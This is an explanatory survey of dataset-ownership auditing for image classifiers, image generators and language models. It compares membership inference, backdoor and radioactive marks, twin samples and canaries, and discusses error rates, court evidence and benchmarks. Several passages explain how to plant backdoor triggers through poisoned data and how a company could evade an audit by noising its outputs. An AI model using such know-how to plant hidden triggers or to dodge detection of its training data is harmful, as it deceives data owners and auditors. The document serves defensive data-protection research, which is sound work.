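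1. For each of several hundred ordinary pictures, the owner searches for the nearest version that lies right on the boundary of a label. This needs only the labels the service returns.
2. The owner adds random noise $\varepsilon_i$ to that version $N$ times and sends the results. With $s_i = 1$ if the model gives the label and $s_i = -1$ if not, the direction is roughly

$$g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\, \varepsilon_i$$

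3. On their own computer, the owner calculates the cosine between $g$ and the secret pattern, and subtracts the average cosine for random patterns. A t-test then compares the highest values for "magpie" with the highest values for other labels.

The test uses the highest scores because most pictures show nothing unusual. In one experiment, only about 26% of the scores for the planted label were above every score for the other labels. But with 20 pictures, the chance that at least one scores that high is $1 - 0.74^{20}$, or 99.8%.

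Guo and colleagues tried four kinds of mark on two image collections. The p-value was $10^{-12}$ or lower for models trained on the marked data, and at least 0.74 for models trained on unmarked data or on data with a different mark. They also measured how much information the queries share with the marked pictures. For a square patch on CIFAR-10, the score was 64 for an ordinary backdoor audit, 18 for ZeroMark and 16 for unmarked pictures.

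This secrecy makes ZeroMark less efficient and less robust. One check takes about 30 minutes on CIFAR-10. ZeroMark also needs a mark with a fixed target label, which excludes untargeted backdoors. Shao and colleagues found that a company could raise ZeroMark's p-value to 1 by adding a little noise to its model's answers, which lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. The model still gave the planted label to every marked picture, and the plain backdoor test still detected the mark. However, only one of their ten false claims against ZeroMark succeeded, which they attributed to its more complicated procedure.

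So far, only experiments support the secrecy, though Guo and colleagues hope to prove it later. The company also still has the dataset and the model, which both contain the mark even if the queries don't.

The third step is harder for a court because only the owner knows the pattern. A judge has to see it, trust the owner or appoint an examiner. A *zero-knowledge proof* might offer another option. It convinces others that a calculation came out as stated without showing them its secret input. *Proving AI Authorship Without Revealing the Watermark* (2026), from the software company Nethermind, proposes such proofs for marks in AI-generated text. In a dataset audit, the photographers would prove that the key inside their commitment, applied to a recorded list of answers, gives the stated p-value. The court would still have to verify that the answers came from the audited model, and the method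 would be useless if the queries had already exposed the key.

### A fresh key for each release or customer

If the owner has to disclose a key, they can at least limit the damage. The photographers could use a new key for each yearly release, so that revealing the 2026 key in court leaves the 2027 pictures protected. They could also put several keys in one release and reveal one per dispute, but each key would then have fewer samples behind it, which makes the audit less effective. At a 5% false positive rate, an owner with 5,000 twin pairs under one key can catch 90% of guilty companies if the published version wins about 52% of the time. With ten keys of 500 pairs each, it would have to win 56.5% of the time for the same detection rate.

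A separate key for every customer can also show whose copy leaked, which would help the contributors whom a data broker had cheated. This works only if people register before downloading. With 200 customers, the owner has to run 200 tests and divide the 5% false-positive limit by 200, to 0.025%. With 100 twin pairs per customer, a model would have to favour the published version in at least 68 pairs to meet that limit, and one that favours it 80% of the time would still almost always be caught.

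Giving customers differently marked copies weakens stealthiness, because two customers who compare their copies will see which pictures differ, and those are the marked ones. They cannot make this comparison if the owner releases a single public version.

### What courts have relied on

Courts have decided cases about training data without any such test. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US federal court ruled that training on books did not violate copyright. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) notes that the ruling relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (February 2025), the court had the training material. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, it compared 2,830 questions that Ross had used for training with the summaries of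 legal rulings in Thomson Reuters' database, and found strong circumstantial evidence that 2,243 summaries had been copied.

Zhang and colleagues observe that plaintiffs who lack such records have usually shown that a model reproduces their work. This evidence involves no secret, so a newspaper can print the prompt and the output in its complaint, and the company it is suing can try the prompt itself.

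Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision of 1993, US federal judges have admitted statistical tests as evidence only if they find them reliable, and they may consider, among other things, a method's known or potential error rate. In August 2026, a group of authors asked a federal judge in California not to exclude an expert who had tested whether a language model memorises their works and styles, as the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Authors* (2026). They argued that the expert's method easily meets the standard, but this is one side's view and not a ruling.

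Some researchers already design marks with this standard in mind. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports a 73.4% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate for a seven-billion-parameter language model with a 10% marking rate. A positive result is therefore 73.4 times as likely from a model trained on the marked data as from one that wasn't, and the paper notes that forensic statisticians commonly call any ratio above 10 strong evidence. But if only ten of 200 companies had used the data, about one in five of those whose models tested positive would still be innocent. The ratio also assumes that the owner tests a single key. An owner who tried 1,000 keys at the 1% level would get a positive result from almost any model, and the ratio would fall to about 1.

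Ertan and colleagues doubt that membership inference can serve as evidence on its own. They consider a case where the judge can't see the training data and the company paraphrased the text before training, and they found that existing tests weakened sharply on models trained on paraphrases. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) argues that a positive score can't prove an individual copyright or licensing claim, because it may come from closely similar material instead of the plaintiff's own copy. A mark based on a random key answers this second objection if the similar material doesn't carry the mark, so an owner who expects to go to court gains the most from drawing a random key and sealing it before release.

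## Does any method meet all six objectives, and how should an owner choose?

No method that researchers have compared so far meets all six objectives. Shao and colleagues rated their nine audits on robustness, distinctiveness, fidelity, stealthiness and efficiency, and none did well on all five. Fidelity was mostly high, efficiency varied widely, and robustness and distinctiveness were weak in almost all of them. Audits that rely on internal features were the stealthiest.

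The axes leave out effectiveness, so an audit that ignored the model and always answered no could score well on them. It would leave the data unchanged, need no computation and never lead to an accusation, so it would get top marks for fidelity, stealthiness, efficiency and distinctiveness. It might even count as robust, since no attack could change its answer. Real methods can benefit from the same omission. When a trainer fine-tuned a pre-trained network on the owner's data without trying to hide it, dataset inference gave a p-value of 0.06 and narrowly failed to detect the use.

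The scores are also relative, so a method can score well by failing less often than the other eight. In the experiments behind the chart, every method failed to detect real use of the dataset under at least one attack that lowered the accuracy of the trainer's model by less than ten points.

The lack of an overall winner is unsurprising in itself. If nine methods were ranked independently at random on five objectives, the chance that one of them would come first on all five would be 1 in 6,561. An owner needs to know whether a method is good enough on each objective.

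### When can an owner rule a method out?

An owner can safely drop a method if another one *dominates* it, meaning that the other is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. This requires no decision about which objectives matter most. The results of Ren and colleagues for two backdoors, with 1% of CIFAR-10 marked, come close to an example:

| | DVBW | UBWP |
|---|---|---|
| Per-sample true positive rate | 92.4% | 91.9% |
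| The same with strong noise in the outputs | 85.6% | 68.4% |
| Accuracy lost | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| PSNR of marked pictures | 30.9 dB | 25.1 dB |
| False alarms for an uninvolved owner, five owners in training | 2.8% | 84.7% |

The half-point gap in the first row could be due to chance, but DVBW is clearly better on the rest. On these figures alone, an owner would drop UBWP. But UBWP scatters the model's wrong answers so that an outsider can't choose which one it gives, and none of the five rows measures that. An owner who counts this protection as part of fidelity has a reason to keep UBWP.

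Eliminating dominated methods, those that another method beats on every objective, rarely shortens a list by much. If nine methods were ranked at random on each of six objectives, about eight would remain on average, because nearly every method would beat each of the others on at least one objective.

### The families compared

The grades below are absolute. "Good" means an owner could probably rely on the method for that objective, and "poor" means the method has failed in ordinary use or has an obvious weakness.

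| Family | Effectiveness | Fidelity | Robustness | Distinctiveness | Stealthiness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Fair: weak evidence per sample | Good: data unchanged | Poor: relies on overfitting | Poor: flags similar pictures | Good: no mark to find | Fair: several extra models |
| Dataset inference | Fair: missed a fine-tuned model | Good: data unchanged, but some held back | Poor: relies on overfitting | Poor: accused an independent model | Good: no mark to find | Fair: extra model and scoring network |
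| Backdoor, wrong labels | Good: can work with five marked pictures | Fair: small loss, but others can trigger errors | Fair: outlasts most marks | Fair: no guarantee unless the pattern is random | Poor: labels look wrong | Good: a script and about 200 queries |
| Backdoor, correct labels | Fair: varies by method | Fair: little loss at 1% marked, often large at 10% | Fair: varies by method | Fair: no guarantee unless the pattern is random | Good: labels match the pictures | Fair: often needs a surrogate model |
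| Radioactive mark | Fair: works best with the model's weights | Fair: little loss at 1%, large at 10% | Fair: survived fine-tuning and noise | Good: known error rate | Good: faint, labels correct | Fair: needs a surrogate model |
| Domain watermark | Poor: failed on a transformer | Good: plants correct answers | Poor: lost under many attacks | Fair: no proven limit | Good: faint, labels correct | Fair: needs trained networks |
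| Twin samples | Fair: needs many pairs | Good: almost no loss | Fair: extra pairs offset noise | Good: proven limit if the coin tosses are honest | Good: faint, labels correct | Fair: thousands of queries |
| Canaries and keyed text marks | Fair: needs repeated exposure | Fair: rewriting can change meaning | Poor: removing duplicates weakens them | Good: proven limit | Fair: random strings look odd to software | Fair: cheap to make, many queries |

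No method is graded "good" on all six objectives, and only three have no "poor" grade: backdoors with correct labels, radioactive marks and twin samples. Twin samples come closest to meeting all six because they also have the most "good" grades (three). On these grades they dominate membership inference and dataset inference, but dominance only matters among methods that the owner can still use. Twin samples have to be made before release, so an owner who has already published everything can't use them.

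The grades are too coarse to choose between methods with similar grades. Radioactive marks get no better grade than twin samples on any objective, yet with 1% of CIFAR-10 marked, their per-sample true positive rate was 23%, compared with 8% for twins.

### How the setting changes the choice

It is safer to set a minimum for each objective, discard every method that falls short on any of them, and then pick the remaining method that does best on the objective that matters most. Adding up the grades instead would be a mistake, because a high total can hide a fatal weakness.

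**Data already published.** An owner whose archive has been online for ten years can't mark the copies already published, so only the methods in the first two rows of the table are left. Both are poor at avoiding false accusations. If the owner withheld a random share of the pictures, comparing the published and withheld pictures gives a valid test. Otherwise, a positive result can help the owner decide which company to investigate, but it doesn't justify an accusation. The owner can still mark any pictures added from now on.

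In a **court case**, the false positive rate matters most, and an owner might insist on at most 0.005%. Twin samples, radioactive marks and canaries can all meet such a limit because the owner's random choice fixes the error rate. Of these, the owner should choose the one that most reliably detects real use in the kind of model they expect to test.

For a **medical dataset**, fidelity comes first, and average accuracy is not enough to establish it. A hospital is unlikely to accept a scan classifier with a planted error, even if it does well on ordinary scans, which rules out both kinds of backdoor. Twin samples plant no error but do alter the scans. If that is also unacceptable, the owner can publish a random 90% of the scans unchanged and keep the other 10% for comparison.

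Suppose a photographer supplies 50 of the 50,000 pictures in a training set, or 0.1%. Only three of the ten classifier marks in DWBench produced a correct verdict at that rate, and all three were backdoors. The photographer therefore has to accept the drawbacks of backdoors or go without an audit. In a training set of a billion pictures, even an archive of 50,000 photographs would make up only 0.005%, half the lowest rate that Ren and colleagues tested.

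Two of these settings coincide when a small contributor wants to sue, which takes both a strong signal and a very low false positive rate. A backdoor could provide both if the owner drew its pattern at random and the model reacted to it more strongly than to 19,999 unused patterns. A model that wasn't trained on the data would pass that test at most once in 20,000 draws, or 0.005% of the time. Testing each pattern on ten pictures would take 200,000 queries, or $300 at $1.50 per 1,000. The patterns would have to differ enough that a model trained on one didn't react to the others.

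### A published guide

Du and colleagues offer practitioners a decision tree that starts with whether the owner may alter the dataset and whether retraining is feasible. The second condition presumably means that someone will still train a model on the marked dataset, since marks can't affect a model that already exists. If either condition fails, the owner chooses an audit without marks. Which audit to choose depends on the task, because those that measure distances to a decision boundary work mainly for classifiers, while those based on a model's outputs or internal representations also suit other models.

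If both conditions hold, the guide recommends backdoors, which performed well and require little of the owner. Radioactive marks are mainly for owners with access to the model's internals, and colour shifts are mainly for those who know colour transformations well.

The guide is a sensible first filter, but it works unevenly in the four settings above. It recommends backdoors for the small contributor, which is probably right. It also recommends them for the medical owner, although targeted backdoors create security risks, according to the survey. For the court case, it has no step for deciding what false positive rate the owner can accept. It correctly recommends an audit without marks for the owner of a published archive, but a positive result from such an audit may not be strong enough to act on.

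Its evidence is also narrow, because the experiments cover only image classifiers and test audits without marks only on CIFAR-10. The advice to use output-based audits for other kinds of model is therefore based on how those audits work rather than on a comparison. Twin samples have no branch, even though they suit two of the four settings.

### From classifiers to image generators

A ranking for classifiers may not hold for image generators. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned three generators on Pokémon pictures, celebrity photographs and paintings. The table gives their main results for Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 833 Pokémon pictures. The first number in each pair is the per-sample true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate, and the second is the verification success rate. A lower FID means better images.

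| Method | Neural network makes the mark? | 50% marked | 20% | 10% | FID at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnTruth | No | 100% / 1.0 | 100% / 1.0 | 99% / 1.0 | 512 |
| DiagnoB | No | 100% / 1.0 | 100% / 1.0 | 99% / 1.0 | 289 |
| DwtWM | No | 95% / 1.0 | 81% / 1.0 | 78% / 1.0 | 84 |
| GaussWM | No | 87% / 1.0 | 78% / 1.0 | 65% / 0 | 106 |
| DiagnoM | No | 40% / 0 | 5% / 0 | 2% / 0 | 81 |
| Siren | Yes | 100% / 1.0 | 100% / 1.0 | 98% / 1.0 | 112 |
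| AdvWM | Yes | 99% / 1.0 | 96% / 1.0 | 95% / 1.0 | 88 |
| GenWM | Yes | 93% / 1.0 | 88% / 1.0 | 83% / 1.0 | 297 |
| RIW | Yes | 98% / 1.0 | 88% / 1.0 | 71% / 0 | 105 |
| FTShield | Yes | 73% / 0.2 | 39% / 0 | 33% / 0 | 70 |

The benchmark includes methods for both classifiers and generators that mark pictures by warping them slightly. For classifiers, WANet gave the right verdict in every run with 1% of the pictures marked. For generators, DiagnoB and DiagnoM build on the same idea. DiagnoB succeeded with 10% marked but not with 2%, and DiagnoM, which adds no trigger word to the captions, failed even with 50%.

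On classifiers, marks made with a neural network mostly gave weaker signals than fixed patterns. But on this generator, two such marks, Siren and AdvWM, nearly matched the strongest fixed patterns and degraded the images much less. Ren and colleagues conclude that classifiers and generators need different marks.

The ranking also changes with the generator and the pictures. With the Kandinsky 2.2 generator, most methods almost never gave the right verdict, even when half the pictures were marked. DwtWM's per-sample rate stayed below 5% on all three collections. Ren and colleagues suggest that many marks survive in cartoons because cartoons have large flat areas, whereas a model learning detailed pictures suppresses the same signals as noise. Bird photographs are full of detail, such as feathers and leaves, so their owner should expect results closer to those for the celebrities and paintings.

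Five other methods try to plant a message, such as a customer's number, instead of a yes-or-no mark. Only one passed verification, even when every picture was marked.

The benchmark's conclusions about combining marks also call for caution. In its table, GenWM passes at most 9% of samples when its mark is added second, although Ren and colleagues write that Siren, RIW and GenWM keep a strong signal whether their mark is added before or after another one.

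### Models trained without labels

*Contrastive learning* trains a network on unlabelled pictures by teaching it to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture, such as two different crops. A mark that depends on changing labels can't work without labels. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* examined six backdoor attacks on such networks and turned the four suitable ones into marks. It tested these marks with four training schemes on CIFAR-10 and on 100 classes of ImageNet.

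The owner sends the suspect model $n$ pictures of different things, first without the mark and then with it. If $x_i$ is the model's output for picture $i$, the average similarity between the unmarked pictures is

$$S = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(x_i, x_j)$$

and $S'$ is the same average for the marked ones. A model trained on the marked data tends to give similar outputs to anything that carries the mark, so the difference $\Delta = S' - S$ should be large. The planted response can be quite unreliable and still show up. The patch mark SSL-Backdoor produced the planted answer only 13% to 39% of the time on CIFAR-10, yet its $\Delta$ was usually well above that of other models.

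In the table, a higher SSIM means the marked pictures look more like the originals. The other columns give $\Delta$ for the models' features. The range covers the four models trained on the marked data, and the number in brackets is the highest value among 12 models not trained on it.

| Mark | SSIM, CIFAR-10 | $\Delta$, CIFAR-10 | SSIM, ImageNet | $\Delta$, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor (small patch) | 0.88 | 0.054–0.157 (0.055) | 0.99 | 0.004–0.006 (0.004) |
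| CTRL (faint colour pattern) | 0.95 | 0.007–0.315 (0.011) | 0.99 | below 0.001 (0.005) |
| BLTO (optimised pattern) | 0.95 | 0.074–0.132 (0.044) | 0.83 | 0.110–0.239 (0.119) |
| NA (patch and two pictures joined) | 0.12 | 0.136–0.558 (0.103) | 0.22 | 0.144–0.599 (0.047) |

On CIFAR-10, CTRL looks like a reasonable choice for three of the four training schemes. On the larger ImageNet pictures, it is almost invisible, but the models don't learn it. They don't learn the patch there either, because a patch of fixed size covers much less of a larger picture. NA works in every case but is easy to see. BLTO is the compromise. Its signal in the models' confidence scores grew when the researchers fine-tuned the networks for other tasks, while CTRL's mostly shrank.

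The paper recommends a threshold of 0.10 to 0.12 for BLTO's features on ImageNet. But one innocent model reached 0.119 and one guilty model only 0.110, so no threshold classifies all 16 models correctly. Sixteen models are also too few to establish error rates. A mark that detects only half of all guilty models would detect all four guilty models here about 6% of the time, and a test that wrongly flags 20% of innocent models would flag none of the 12 here about 7% of the time.

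### Language models, stage by stage

Shao and colleagues left generative models out of their benchmark because they considered the existing audits too immature to test fairly under attack. A single dataset is usually a tiny part of the training data, and the outputs vary randomly. The owner may also have only a suspicious output and no access to the model that produced it.

*Watershed*, a benchmark presented at ICML 2026, tests both marks and membership inference on language models. It divides the process into data preparation, training, black-box auditing and later uses of the result. Methods that do well at one stage or task don't necessarily do well at another. An owner could therefore choose a mark that is easy to find in the prepared text but can't be detected in the trained model.

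The benchmark covers three uses of the result, and they require different things from a method:

- **Membership audit** asks whether the model trained on the owner's text, which is the question a dataset audit normally answers.
- **Source attribution** asks which of several owners a model or an output drew on. In *Waterfall* (2024), up to 100 owners each marked 4,000 scientific abstracts with their own key, and a language model was fine-tuned on all of them. Adding owners made their marks only slightly harder to verify, and sending more queries made them easier. Lu, Wang and colleagues, in *WASA*, use marks to trace a generated text to the data provider who contributed to it.
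- **Unlearning verification** asks whether a company that promised to remove a dataset's influence from its model has really done so. Lu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *WaterDrum*, measure this with text marks, because a model's general performance may barely change if the deleted text resembles text that it kept.

A mark for an ordinary audit should survive as much later training as possible, but a mark used to check unlearning should fade as the text's influence on the model fades. If it outlasted everything else the model learned from the dataset, an honest company would appear to have broken its promise to remove the data's influence.

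### Testing before release

Since rankings change with the model, the pictures and the task, an owner should try the two or three best candidates before publishing anything. The bird archive's owner, for example, could train 20 classifiers on marked pictures and 20 on unmarked ones, using the kinds of network that companies are likely to choose. At six hours each on one graphics card, the 40 models would take ten days per candidate. If the audit caught all 20 marked models, the owner could be fairly confident that it detects at least 86% of real use on networks like those. Twenty unmarked models are too few to show that false accusations are rare enough for a lawsuit, so the owner still has to rely on a random choice made before release for that assurance.
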